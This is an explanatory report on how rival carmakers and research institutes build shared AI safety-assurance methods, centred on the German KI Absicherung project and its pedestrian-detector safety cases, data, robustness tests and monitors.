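# Precompetitive industry consortia and shared methods for AI assurance

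## What precompetitive assurance consortia are and how they work

A precompetitive assurance consortium is a group of organisations, most of them commercial rivals, that work out together how to show that a technology is safe before any of them builds a product on the results. Research institutes usually take part, and the work often receives public money. Carmakers, rail suppliers and drug companies have formed such groups, and the largest AI developers now run joint bodies with some of the same aims.

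Such groups form when several companies face the same gap. Suppose four carmakers each want to sell a self-driving car that spots pedestrians with a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following an engineer's rules. Each company has to convince a regulator and its own lawyers that the network is safe enough. The industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, but a network can overlook a pedestrian even when every part of it works as designed. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of shortfall. But as Borg, Henriksson and colleagues point out in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), standards at this level contain only high-level requirements, so each company must decide for itself how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

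Hüger (2021) argued more bluntly in *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a Volkswagen slide deck, that nobody can apply the established safety processes to this technology. He added that test driving would not fill the gap, partly because software keeps changing after the test. The research institute fortiss, on its *KI Absicherung* page about the same German project, says more mildly that existing processes do not transfer easily, which is probably closer to the truth. Much of the old routine (list the hazards, set requirements, test against them) carries over, but it is still unsettled which tests of a neural network count and how good the results must be. Railways have the same problem. Slides from safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless regional trains, list the lack of any rail safety standard for AI-based perception as an obstacle.

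### Terms, and one small safety case

Precompetitive research is research that rivals do jointly because its results underlie all their products without distinguishing any of them. In practice, people use the word more loosely. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) found no single accepted definition in the drug industry. US competition law does not recognise the category either, so the label gives no immunity. A rough test is whether a buyer would choose one firm's product over another's because of the thing in question. By that test, a better pedestrian detector is competitive, while an agreed way of measuring detectors is not. Some things fall in between, such as a large collection of images of pedestrians in fog, which is as useful for training a detector as for testing one.

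Assurance means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assurance method is any repeatable procedure, metric, dataset, tool or argument pattern that helps to produce that confidence. Assurance usually takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines an argument as "a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim". The overall claim rests on sub-claims, which may rest on further sub-claims, and the lowest of these rest on evidence such as test results. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents this structure as a diagram.

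Borg's team published a complete safety case for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The top claim is that the car brakes by itself if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. The claim covers only SMIRK's narrow operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. These are a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The car may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake hard for no reason, which can also kill and which the driver cannot counteract. The safety case therefore splits the claim into numerical sub-claims. The detector must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and produce at most one false detection per thousand images.

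The evidence came from about 209,000 simulated images not used in training. The detector alone scored 96.1% on the first measure but made about two false detections per thousand images, double the limit. With a filter that rejects anything unlike the training data, false detections fell to 0.15 per thousand. The filter also rejected some real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still under the ceiling. The car braked in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away and the car hit them at almost full speed.

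The form of the argument cannot settle whether that is safe. The 93% figure came from a worked example in AMLAS, the University of York's method for building safety cases for machine learning. KAN, Germany's commission on workplace safety and standards, observes that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe". The paper is also inconsistent about a further sub-claim. Its requirements allow two or more misses in 1% of five-frame sequences, but its results table applies a limit of 3%, and the complete system's rate was 2.3%. With a shared method, the four carmakers would still have to make such choices, but they could make them once, and an assessor could compare the answers.

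### The parts of a consortium

A consortium is a group of independent organisations that have signed a contract to carry out a defined project together. Commonly, a ministry covers part of the cost and the members pay the rest. KI Absicherung, the project that Hüger described, had a budget of 41 million euros, of which the German economics ministry contributed 19.2 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The government's motive was partly industrial, since the AI strategy behind the grant aimed to secure German carmakers' lead in automated driving.

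The partners in such a project are typically manufacturers, their suppliers, technology firms and research institutes. Their consortium agreement sets out who owns, sees and may use each result. *What Is Pre-Competitive Research?*, a primer from WAITRO, an association of research organisations, lists such intellectual property terms, shared funding and a steering committee as the usual features of these projects.

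Rivals also need a shared test object, an example system that is nobody's product, so that every partner can try its methods without revealing its own designs. KI Absicherung used a pedestrian detector. A successor project with 24 partners, which DLR's *When AI takes the wheel* (2025) describes as pre-competitive, has chosen a pedestrian detector again. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* explains that the partners will work through three use cases of increasing complexity. A shared test object is less realistic than a commercial product, so a method that works on it may still fail on the system a member sells.

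The partners divide the work into packages, each with its own team and task. One package usually covers dissemination, which means sharing the results outside the consortium. Four of KI Absicherung's five subprojects built the assurance strategy, and the fifth, according to Fraunhofer IKS, handled exchange with standards bodies and certification authorities. Dissemination also suffers most from a fixed end date. Borg and colleagues wanted to keep SMIRK's data available after their funding stopped, but no project partner volunteered to host it for the long term.

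### Why rivals join, and why they hold back

Sharing assurance methods saves companies money. If four carmakers each invent a way to assess pedestrian detectors, they pay four times for much the same thing. Each also has a stake in how well its rivals test, because if one company's car kills someone, the public and the regulator may lose trust in all of them. Regulators would also rather learn one method than ten. Contreras and Vertinsky recount that the US Food and Drug Administration launched an initiative in 2004 to get drug companies to share data and expertise and so produce more reliable testing methods.

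A company that stays out of a consortium can read the published results for free, and one that joins can send its second-best people. A speaker quoted in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011) expected companies to send their best people and find ways to open up their data, but neither happens automatically. The Institute of Medicine notes that the former competitors who came together in SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' consortium of the 1980s, were wary of one another at first.

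They had reason to be, because know-how leaks. Majewski, in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, studied the contracts behind American research consortia and found that members who compete directly in existing markets are more likely to outsource their collaborative research. Outsourcing protects their secrets, but they learn less from one another, and the law that encouraged such consortia was meant to promote that learning. This may partly explain why research institutes are so central to the German projects.

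Assurance work raises liability concerns that most joint research does not. Borg and colleagues found their industry partners extremely reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest responsibility for the safety case, and they warn that legal discussions can stall a project completely. They therefore removed most traces of which partner had contributed what and added disclaimers that SMIRK is for simulators only. They concede that this weakens the study. It is also awkward for shared assurance work in general, because someone is supposed to take responsibility for the argument a safety case makes.

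### From research report to regulation

A consortium's results start out as non-binding reports and papers. The results normally have to be written into a series of increasingly formal documents before they change what other companies do.

| Document | Who has to agree | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Research report | The project's partners | None |
| Pre-standard (DIN SPEC, ISO PAS) | DIN SPEC: a temporary group of three or more organisations. ISO PAS: an ISO working group or an outside organisation | Voluntary and provisional, with a review or expiry date |
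| Full standard | A committee under full rules on membership, participation and approval | Voluntary, unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it |
| Regulation | Governments | Binding where national law applies it |

The documents in the second row differ greatly in how much agreement they require. DIN, the German standards institute, promotes the DIN SPEC in *Today's idea. Tomorrow's standard* as the fastest way to turn research into a marketable product. It says a DIN SPEC takes only a few months and does not require consensus. According to DIN's description of the procedure, members decide by simple majority and need not publish a draft for comment. KAN (2024) points out that three organisations are enough to write one, and that they need not represent different interests. DIN does check that the document will not conflict with existing standards. A Publicly Available Specification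 (PAS) from ISO, the international standards organisation, requires broader agreement and lasts at most six years, after which ISO must convert it into a standard or withdraw it.

KAN thinks safety rules don't belong in fast-track documents. Full standards committees must follow rules about who sits on them, how affected groups take part and who approves the text, and the fast-track procedures suspend many of these rules. Europe's standards bodies already exclude safety matters from their fast-track workshop agreements. KAN deals with workplaces, but its objection applies reasonably well to roads too, since the pedestrians a braking rule is meant to protect were not represented when three companies wrote it. For urgent cases, KAN recommends a technical specification, which comes out sooner than a standard but still goes through a full committee.

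At the top, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, which require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system and show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the January draft already required a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The rules mostly don't prescribe a method. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that they rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Where countries apply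 the rules, the four carmakers must now produce a safety case, but they still have to work out how to argue it.

Some methods skip the middle steps of this ladder. For example, a drug regulator can decide directly that companies may rely on a test for a stated purpose, a decision called qualification.

### Consortium, standards body, self-regulator, auditor

A research consortium is easily confused with other kinds of organization. It develops methods for a few years and then dissolves, and it has no power over anyone, including its own members. A standards body such as ISO or DIN is permanent and publishes agreed technical rules, but seldom does the research behind them. (KAN also calls the temporary groups that write DIN SPECs "consortia", though they may do no research.) An industry self-regulator sets rules for its own members and checks that they comply, so it needs a way to enforce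 the rules, such as the threat of expulsion. An outside auditor examines and judges one company's system or procedures.

These roles can overlap, which causes problems. An auditor who helped write a method will understand it better than most, but will also be slower to find fault with it. A good method from a consortium is also no evidence that any member's product would pass. Someone other than the seller should preferably apply the method to that product to find out.

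### How to judge one

The first question about any consortium is what it produced. A metric or dataset that outsiders can use is more valuable than a framework diagram, even one that many partners approved.

When KI Absicherung ended in 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS announced that the project's results would go to the committee drafting ISO/PAS 8800, a pre-standard on AI in road vehicles. The announcement shows an intent to share the results, not that anyone adopted them. A committee can ignore what it receives, companies may not use a method that a standard includes, and regulators may not accept a method that companies use.

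Accounts of consortia need scrutiny because most come from people who ran or funded them. Fraunhofer IAIS, for example, credits KI Absicherung with creating an industry consensus, but it co-led the project. The methods also need scrutiny. The SMIRK team built the system, wrote the safety case and judged the test results itself, and it tested the system only in a simulator. However, the team published enough detail for readers to find the weak points, and few companies have published as much about a system on the road.

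## KI Absicherung: how rival carmakers organised a joint project

KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. The VDA, the German car industry's association, started it as part of a flagship initiative on automated driving (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, 2022). The economics ministry funded it through an existing programme for new vehicle technology, which already called for standardisable tests. In *KI Absicherung – Schlussbericht* (2022), the German aerospace centre DLR's final report on the project, Schicktanz and Gimm argue that carmakers can stay competitive internationally only if they cooperate in recording, managing and evaluating driving data.

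The VDA's initiative led to four AI projects, the KI Familie ("AI family"). KI Absicherung was the first to start and the first to finish. The others included KI Data Tooling and KI Wissen, which, according to fortiss' *Project closure*, covered knowledge integration, extraction and conformance. The ministry and the industry coordinated the family so that projects could share results. For example, KI Data Tooling used synthetic data from KI Absicherung until it had generated its own. A parallel project outside the family, VVM, worked on validating the whole chain of functions in an automated car, while KI Absicherung dealt only with individual AI functions within that chain.

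### Partners and money

Fraunhofer IAIS lists 24 partners in KI Absicherung: four carmakers (Volkswagen, Audi, BMW and Opel); five suppliers, including Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF; seven technology firms, such as Intel; and eight research institutes. Volkswagen led the consortium, with Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy and scientific coordinator. Audi belongs to Volkswagen, so the four carmakers represented three competing groups, and Mercedes-Benz is not on the list. Rivalry was probably stronger among the suppliers, because several of them sell similar sensors to the same customers.

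Other counts differ. Nagel (2022) counts 28 partners in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, the final report of Valeo's German subsidiary. That total matches the 24 plus three outside technology firms and the company that ran the project office. Andreas Bär, a researcher on the project, also mentions subcontractors. Fraunhofer's list omits fortiss, which contributed several strands of research.

Public money covered a little under half of the 41-million-euro budget. Some shares were tiny. DLR, for example, received about 156,000 euros, mostly for ten person-months of work. Valeo needed more staff hours than planned and paid for the extra hours itself.

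Partners had their own grant numbers and wrote their own final reports. *Individueller Abschlussbericht der Intel Deutschland GmbH im Verbundprojekt KI Absicherung* (Grau, Günther and Hagn, 2023) covers Intel's share in 50 pages, and *KI-Absicherung partnerspezifischer Abschlussbericht* (Gottschalk, Bracke and colleagues, 2022) covers the University of Wuppertal's in 38. Anyone may download these two reports, but no one may redistribute them. Nagel's report is 169 pages long and includes the progress notes that Valeo wrote every six months. Valeo was much franker in these notes than in the closing summary, which it addressed to its funder.

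### Five sub-projects and 147 results

The first sub-project built the pedestrian detectors. The second generated artificial sensor data for training and testing them, the third developed methods to find and reduce their weaknesses, and the fourth assembled the overall safety argument. The fifth handled management, publicity and contact with standards bodies. The five sub-projects contained 24 work packages, and the partners shared the leadership. BMW headed the data sub-project, for example, while Valeo led packages on combining camera and laser data and on describing traffic situations. When BMW staff were absent in the first half of 2020, Valeo temporarily took over one of BMW's packages.

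A management team coordinated the work and reported to a steering committee, and TÜV Rheinland Consulting supervised the project for the ministry. Because the sub-projects depended heavily on one another, the partners set up processes that spanned them, each with its own owner. Valeo owned the process for handing finished neural networks to the teams that would examine them. Developers were to release their code every six months in a common format, with standard scripts and instructions, so that a team at another company could run it.

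The first release came in month 12. Valeo's team added automated tests for the second release, which checked each package for completeness and licences and then attempted a short run. Many packages failed even though other partners were using the same code without trouble. The team scaled the tests back after the third release. Instead, developers could upload their detector's predictions for a shared tool to score, but this service was in demand for only two types of network.

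The partners measured progress against six milestones.

| Milestone | Due | What had to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 (December 2019) | First detectors; first definition of the traffic setting and of the requirements for the safety argument |
| 2 | Month 9 (March 2020) | Rendering pipeline, the software that generates the artificial data, in full operation |
| 3 | Month 18 (December 2020) | First versions of all classes of assurance method |
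| 4 | Month 24 (June 2021) | First derivation of requirements for the AI function from the safety goals |
| 5 | Month 32 (February 2022) | All methods implemented, evaluated and documented; a machine-readable description of the input space |
| 6 | Month 36 (June 2022) | All results |

Nagel states that Valeo met all six milestones in full, but this is limited evidence that the work was on schedule. In June 2020, three months after the rendering pipeline was due, the project still had no model for simulating lidar, the laser scanner that measures distances around a car. The second milestone could count as met because the lidar module was not among the results it required.

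Below the milestones, the first four sub-projects defined 147 results. Nagel sorts them by form: 81 documents, 31 pieces of software, 11 neural networks, 14 sets of data or other content, and 10 items of IT infrastructure. (His table gives the total for IT infrastructure as 19, but the rows add up to 10, and only 10 makes the overall total 147.) More than half of the planned results were documents. Sorted by subject, 40 results were requirements, definitions and the like, 33 were surveys, evaluations and guidelines, and only 18 were assurance methods and measures in the narrow sense. The high share of documents isn't necessarily a fault, since companies that want to test in the same way first have to agree on definitions. But these figures count what the partners planned to produce, so they give little indication of how much of it an outsider could use.

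### The contract

The companies driving the research had a legitimate interest in restricting who used the results. The ministry and the VDA wanted wider use, because the project was supposed to build AI expertise across German industry, including at firms outside it. Nagel explains that the consortium agreement therefore assigned different levels of confidentiality and permitted use to the planned results. The partners wanted this arrangement to become a model clause. They also had to bundle the 147 results into larger deliverables and decide who would receive each one.

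Valeo's simulated lidar illustrates how such grading works in practice. Valeo's engineers wrote the module to work with Intel's rendering software and gave it to Intel as compiled code, which Intel could run but not easily read. Valeo classed the contents as "background", meaning know-how that a partner brings into a project. One of the module's settings imitated a real Valeo sensor, including the tilt of its rotating mirror. Valeo supplied the interface and a sample application as readable source code, and these counted as "foreground", meaning know-how created within the project.

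Without such an arrangement, Valeo would presumably have offered a cruder model or none. But it has a drawback for assurance, because the other partners were using the module to generate data for judging safety. They could compare its output with their expectations, but they could not inspect how it produced that output.

Other restrictions came from software licensing rather than rivalry. The project kept a list of approved licences, and Valeo's lidar-based detector failed the automated licence check because some of the outside code it used had licences that were not on the list. Licence problems also led Valeo to avoid pretrained networks, so its engineers trained theirs from scratch. With the project's data still changing, they did not get acceptable results at first.

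### Why a pedestrian detector

Pedestrians make up a large share of road deaths, and the car industry has built prototypes to detect them since the 1990s. Cars already on sale can warn a driver about someone in the road. A self-driving car has to meet far higher demands because it relies on such detections when deciding whether to brake or change course, as Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* explains.

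The function was also easy to share. Much of the basic research was public, and Valeo could build its detectors by adapting freely available code, without using anything from its own products. Schicktanz and Gimm describe the detectors as a study example that was still relevant to practice. The partners aimed to cover the state of the art with several detectors. Some used camera images alone, others added distance data, and a third group estimated body posture. The setting was an urban junction.

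The choice left out parts of a real emergency braking system, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk. Valeo noted in June 2021, two years into the project, that nobody in it had looked at this. Most test results up to then were for detecting people in two-dimensional images. To judge what those results meant for a complete braking system, Valeo had to assume fictitious algorithms for the missing parts.

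### Making the shared data

Schicktanz and Gimm explain why the partners used artificial data. Recording real traffic is expensive, people have to mark the pedestrians in the images by hand, and European privacy law severely limits filming in public places. In a simulation, the partners could repeat dangerous situations as often as they liked. They also got correct labels with almost no extra work, because the position of every pedestrian was already stored in the simulation.

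Teams across the project sent their data requests to a work package that merged and ranked them. The data producers then turned a formal description of each scene into simulated camera and lidar recordings. Two companies, BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision, supplied the data in numbered batches called tranches.

The scene descriptions needed a common vocabulary, so a Valeo-led package developed an ontology, a structured catalogue of the road users, objects, weather and light that might matter in the detector's surroundings, and of how each can vary. Engineers can use it to check which combinations a dataset covers and which it lacks.

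DLR compared the artificial traffic with real traffic and found that the early datasets contained too few pedestrians. At its research junction in Braunschweig, sensors recorded 200,000 to 330,000 road users a week, of whom 5.2 to 5.8 per cent were pedestrians and 6.1 to 6.5 per cent cyclists. Mackevision's instructions for later batches reflected these counts.

DLR also searched its recordings for rare and dangerous situations. Recordings from two weeks in June 2019 contained about 700,000 movements, including 408 illegal U-turns. In seven encounters, a turning vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist crossed the same spot within two seconds of each other. Together with RWTH Aachen's automotive institute, DLR transferred the most critical of these to the project's virtual junction and produced 107 variations with different positions, light and weather. The underlying recordings stayed inside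 DLR. Sharing reconstructed scenes looks like a good way for rivals to learn from each other's experience on real roads without exposing the data behind it.

The tranches caused repeated problems. The third, which arrived in the second half of 2020, was the first to include lidar data, and Valeo found that some of the three-dimensional boxes marking objects were wrong or faced the wrong way. Early repairs worked only for stationary objects, so developers had to filter out moving ones before training, which was a problem because the project focused on pedestrians. BIT and Mackevision had shared a specification for labels since November 2019, but in June 2021 the data still did not fully follow it. Valeo's progress note from that month describes a set of repair scripts that automatically downloaded the data, the fixes and the "fixes for fixes". Even then, the three-dimensional boxes in one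 Mackevision tranche could not be matched to its images.

Nagel lists the schedule among the project's main challenges because almost all the work had to run in parallel within 36 months. This included the detectors, data, methods and safety argument, although each needed the one before it, and developers fell back on public datasets for the early releases. Giving the data team a head start of about six months might well have saved time overall, but that is hard to arrange when every partner's grant starts and ends on the same day.

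Valeo had set aside 27 person-months to study how changing the sensors affects a detector, for instance when the lidar moves from the roof to the bumper. No public dataset contained the same scenes recorded from different positions, so Valeo had to wait for the project's own. Meanwhile, its engineers analysed recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft and found that a roof sensor covers a pedestrian's upper body much better than the legs, while sensors at bumper height cover the whole body. Valeo eventually gave up its plan to retrain detectors for new sensor positions, citing late data, conversion problems and poorly synchronised sensors. The project's seventh data tranche finally used Valeo's sensor model, but Valeo left that tranche out of the final release of its lidar-based detector. The tranche's lidar and camera data were not synchronised and its lidars sat in different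 positions, so using it would have required too many changes.

It is also unclear whether the fifth tranche of data was kept purely for testing, as the partners had intended. Valeo wrote in its final progress note that it had trained its lidar-based detector on tranches three, four and five combined, using the project's official division into training and test data. The partners may have revised that division by then. Any overlap between training and test data would matter, because a detector usually does better on data it has already seen, so a safety argument needs results from unseen data.

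### What the partners planned to do with the results

Valeo's plans are the most concrete. It intended to use the results in five product lines from 2025: the Park4U parking system, the Cruise4U and Drive4U driving systems, the Scala lidar, and its front and surround-view cameras. For hardware, Valeo's advance development team in Bietigheim-Bissingen was to take over the results in 2023 and pass its work to the Wemding factory in 2024. Software results were to go to the parent company in France for integration and testing. Valeo's expected market share and revenue are in a separate report that is not public.

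Much of what Valeo wanted to carry over was better perception, such as more precise pedestrian detection from combined camera and lidar data. A carmaker might choose a supplier for its better perception, so this work is competitive by the rough test in the previous section. Only a few items, including the automated test pipeline and the detection of unfamiliar weather, are clearly assurance. The project's common test object therefore also served as product research, which helps to explain why a supplier would pay for its own overtime. It also means that "precompetitive" describes only part of the project.

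The other partners had different uses in mind. The engineering firm umlaut worked on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influence a network's decision, and tried to make them fast enough to monitor a detector while it runs. DLR expected to use its experience in further public projects and in commissions from industry. DLR was already adapting its search for dangerous situations to motorways, and a doctoral project was building on the same methods.

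Outsiders received mainly publications. Forty-one authors from across the consortium wrote a survey of practical methods for AI safety, and Valeo organised a series of workshops on safe AI for driving at a leading computer-vision conference. Valeo also planned to use its knowledge in AIthena, an EU project on trustworthy AI, and to help write ISO/PAS 8800. Schicktanz and Gimm reported in December 2022 that the partners planned to publish a labelled synthetic dataset, but did not give its size or a release date. DLR was preparing to host it on its own servers, but the partners were still discussing the licence.

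## KI Absicherung: the safety argument and the evidence behind it

The partners built their detectors and artificial street scenes to practise arguing that a neural network is safe. Blank and colleagues describe the method as systematically identifying a network's weaknesses, making them measurable and then reducing them. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the project's vision as making the safety of AI functions "provable". But according to Nagel, the partners' working assumption was that it would be difficult to argue that a network is safe by itself, and that they would need further safeguards around it.

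### From the car down to the network

The argument starts with a goal for the whole vehicle, such as injuring no pedestrians. For the detector, this becomes recognising every pedestrian early enough for the car to brake or swerve. Engineers cannot test either goal as written, partly because "every pedestrian" includes people three streets away. At a two-day workshop in December 2019, the partners worked out when a pedestrian counts as relevant.

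To derive requirements for the network from these goals, they used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique for finding commands that a control system might wrongly give or fail to give. Valeo concentrated on the case where the car fails to brake when a pedestrian is inside the zone that is critical at its current speed. The engineers then worked out the ways this could happen, called loss scenarios. Each has an underlying cause, a triggering event and a consequence, and leads to a requirement that would prevent it. In a made-up example, the network might handle noisy images badly (the cause), so that when there is rain on the lens (the trigger), it misses a pedestrian (the consequence). The requirement would be that the network still detects pedestrians in images with a specified amount of noise.

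Early versions of these requirements were unclear and repetitive, and Valeo commented at length on whether they were verifiable. It proposed splitting them into "atomic aspects", each covering a single safety property, and then led the discussions that matched each aspect with metrics. The partners agreed on a final version in the second half of 2021, with less than a year of the project left.

Safety engineers supply the requirements, while machine-learning specialists know how networks tend to fail. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, sort these weaknesses into five groups. A network may generalise poorly to data unlike its training data, or lose accuracy when something disturbs the image. It may give no insight into how it reached a result, produce implausible results such as a pedestrian of impossible size,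 or need too much computing power. High computing demand matters for safety because it leaves less capacity in the car for a backup network.

Sämann and colleagues also distinguish errors from failures. A weakness in the network stays hidden until particular data trigger it and cause an error, such as overlooking a pedestrian. The error becomes a failure of the car only if the rest of the system does not catch it and the situation is critical. A safety measure can therefore work either on the network or on the system around it. They say their paper is not a complete strategy that industry could use.

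The project called such weaknesses "safety concerns", and Hüger lists concerns about the data and metrics as well as the networks. After the project ended, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) built an assurance method on this idea. The table, based on the accounts by Hüger and Nagel, shows how the chain continues for three of these concerns.

| Weakness | Metric | Measure | Claim in the safety case |
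|---|---|---|---|
| Brittleness: small disturbances upset the network | Accuracy on disturbed images compared with clean ones | Training on altered images; filtering images before detection | The network stays accurate enough under each relevant disturbance |
| Unseen inputs | How badly a second network reconstructs the image | A monitor that triggers a backup or ends the drive | The system notices when images differ too much from the training data |
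| Unrepresentative data | Distribution of scenes in the dataset compared with the ODD | Ordering the missing scenes | The dataset covers the ODD, with a suitable balance of common and rare cases |

By September 2021, the partners had developed and evaluated about 80 such measures, according to Hüger. One of them deals with adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people hardly notice but that mislead a network. These changes leave visible traces in a map of the image's frequencies. The measure filters that map, converts it back into an image and passes the result to the detector.

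### Packaging the argument

The KI Absicherung partners drew the argument in GSN, using an editor they developed for the project. The full argument was too large for one team, so the partners divided it with safety contracts. Each contract links assumptions to a guarantee. For instance, a team might guarantee that a detector withstands a certain level of noise, assuming the camera works properly. The team must support that guarantee with evidence, but whoever writes the argument above it needs only the guarantee. This suits a consortium because a team at one company can work on its part without knowing the details of the others.

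However, a guarantee depends on judgement, since Nagel says it is partly up to experts to decide when the evidence is sufficient. At the end of 2020, the partners were still discussing what a "guarantee" could mean for a function that is inherently uncertain.

AI specialists and safety specialists, who had rarely worked together, had to cooperate to get evidence into these packages. Hüger calls their territories "AI Land" and "Safety Land". From June 2020, the project held workshops in which the developers of a method met a "safety buddy", a safety engineer who examined what the method could contribute to the argument. A "test buddy" later helped plan the tests.

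At first, each workshop dealt with one method, and this produced some graphs that the partners left out of the overall safety case. Valeo drew one for Meta LRP, a method based on heatmaps, but nobody had experimental evidence that its argument held. Another was an early worked example about a pedestrian detector that relies on pixels outside the pedestrian's outline. It was very simplified, concerned a monitor rather than the detector, and was based on an approach the partners had since abandoned. The partners were right to leave these graphs out, because untested branches make a safety case look stronger than it is.

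In 2021, the project switched to "evidence workstreams", each of which examined several methods relevant to one idea, usually a single weakness.

### The brittleness workstream

Valeo provided the safety buddy for the workstream on the brittleness of neural networks. Valeo first drew a general pattern for arguing that a network withstands a disturbance, whether from weather, the sensor or an attack. Engineers can reuse the pattern by filling in a specific disturbance. In the last half-year, Valeo held four workshops with the developers of the relevant methods and produced two graphs.

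The first graph covers development and contains a separate argument for each of two training methods that the method makes the network more robust and that its side effects are negligible. Volkswagen contributed AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each training image. The research centre FZI contributed adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training data. Hüger's slides list better robustness and generalisation among the advantages of AugMix, and describe an evaluation on 14 kinds of corruption not used in training.

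The second graph is for assessing a finished network. Its top claim, that the network is robust to the relevant disturbances, is divided into one claim for each type of disturbance. The evidence for each is a comparison of the network's performance on clean images with its performance on images to which software has added the disturbance. Three partners supplied the tests: Merantix for sun and brightness, Opel for random noise, and neurocat, a Berlin testing firm, for local motion blur. Valeo used the results to judge and compare two networks, an ordinary one and one trained with AugMix.

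This is a complete path from claim to evidence, and three companies' tests fit the same pattern. But Nagel reports the comparison without the scores, so readers can't tell how much AugMix helped, whether it made the network worse at anything, or how large a drop in accuracy the partners would accept. The evidence also depends on how realistic the software's simulated disturbances are. If real motion blur looks different from the simulated kind, a good result is weak evidence of how the network would perform in a moving car.

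A similar set of patterns dealt with the data. Valeo's pattern for representativeness requires a dataset to contain a minimum amount of each relevant characteristic and a reasonable balance between common and rare ones. These two requirements are in tension. A realistic mix includes very few people in wheelchairs, for example, but training a detector on many rare cases may make it perform worse overall. Valeo noted in December 2020 that it did not know how to strike this balance. A year later, the pattern called for an "appropriate" balance, which leaves the decision to whoever uses it.

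### A monitor that failed its test

The partners' first trial of the argument, which they called the proof of project concept, relied on a variational autoencoder from Bosch to flag unfamiliar images. This type of network compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error would be a warning not to trust the detector. By June 2020, the partners had drawn a GSN graph with the autoencoder as evidence, although they did not expect to have a working autoencoder until October.

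Valeo then tested the autoencoder on Synthia, a public collection of computer-generated street scenes, because the project's own images varied too little in weather and light. The team trained it on scenes at dawn, then compared its errors on other dawn scenes with those on scenes in autumn, rain and winter nights. The errors overlapped so much that the team could not use them to tell which kind of scene an image came from. The team also tried five other measures of unfamiliarity, which failed too.

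The autoencoder might still have been useful if its reconstruction errors had indicated where a detector was likely to go wrong. To check this, Valeo trained a second network on the same dawn scenes to label every pixel of an image, and compared that network's mistakes with the autoencoder's large reconstruction errors. Valeo found no correlation in the examples it chose or in about 50 further images, and concluded that it could not confirm the autoencoder was effective for its intended use.

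This is one of the more useful results in the report because one company tested another's method, found that it did not work and published the finding in some detail. It also shows that a GSN graph is of little use until someone runs the tests, since the monitor would have failed to recognise a winter night even if the graph had been perfectly logical.

Valeo also built its own monitor by adding a second output branch to the pixel-labelling network and training that branch to reconstruct the input image. The rest of the network stayed frozen, so the addition could not affect its accuracy. Valeo trained the branch on 2,392 dawn images and tested the monitor on 1,775 other dawn images and 13,921 images from ten other conditions, including fog, night and summer.

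The team measured the quality of each reconstruction in decibels, with higher values meaning better reconstructions. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22, and most of the others between 13 and 20, so single images were again hard to tell apart. When the team averaged the scores over sequences of 50 images, the two groups separated completely. The scenes contained five images per second, so the monitor would need ten seconds to produce a reliable result, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 140 metres. Averaging over ten images takes only two seconds but leaves some overlap.

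A ten-second delay may be acceptable for noticing that fog has set in, but it is far too long for a sudden change such as the exit from a tunnel. Valeo expected a higher frame rate to shorten the delay. This is plausible, though images taken closer together are also more alike, so each adds less information. The comparison with Bosch's autoencoder is not quite fair, because Nagel does not describe averaging the autoencoder's scores in the same way. Both tests treated every condition except the training one as foreign, which for Valeo's monitor included summer. A detector might work well in summer, in which case a monitor that flags unfamiliar images would stop a car that was in no danger.

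### How much one test run shows

Another Valeo experiment raises a problem for almost any evidence about neural networks. The team trained the same network four times on the same real driving images, so the copies differed only by chance. Their scores were close, between 56.6% and 57.7%. The score measures how well the areas the network labels overlap with the correct ones, averaged over all object types.

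Although the two copies had similar scores, each was often right where the other was wrong. The team tested this by combining their predictions, using the correct answers to choose between them. The score rose to 64.2%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if both copies had made the same mistakes. A car couldn't do this on the road, where the correct answers aren't available, but the test shows how much the copies differ.

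Two networks with the same overall score may overlook different pedestrians. A manufacturer that retrains its detector for a software update therefore cannot assume that its old analysis of what the detector misses still applies, even if the overall score has not changed.

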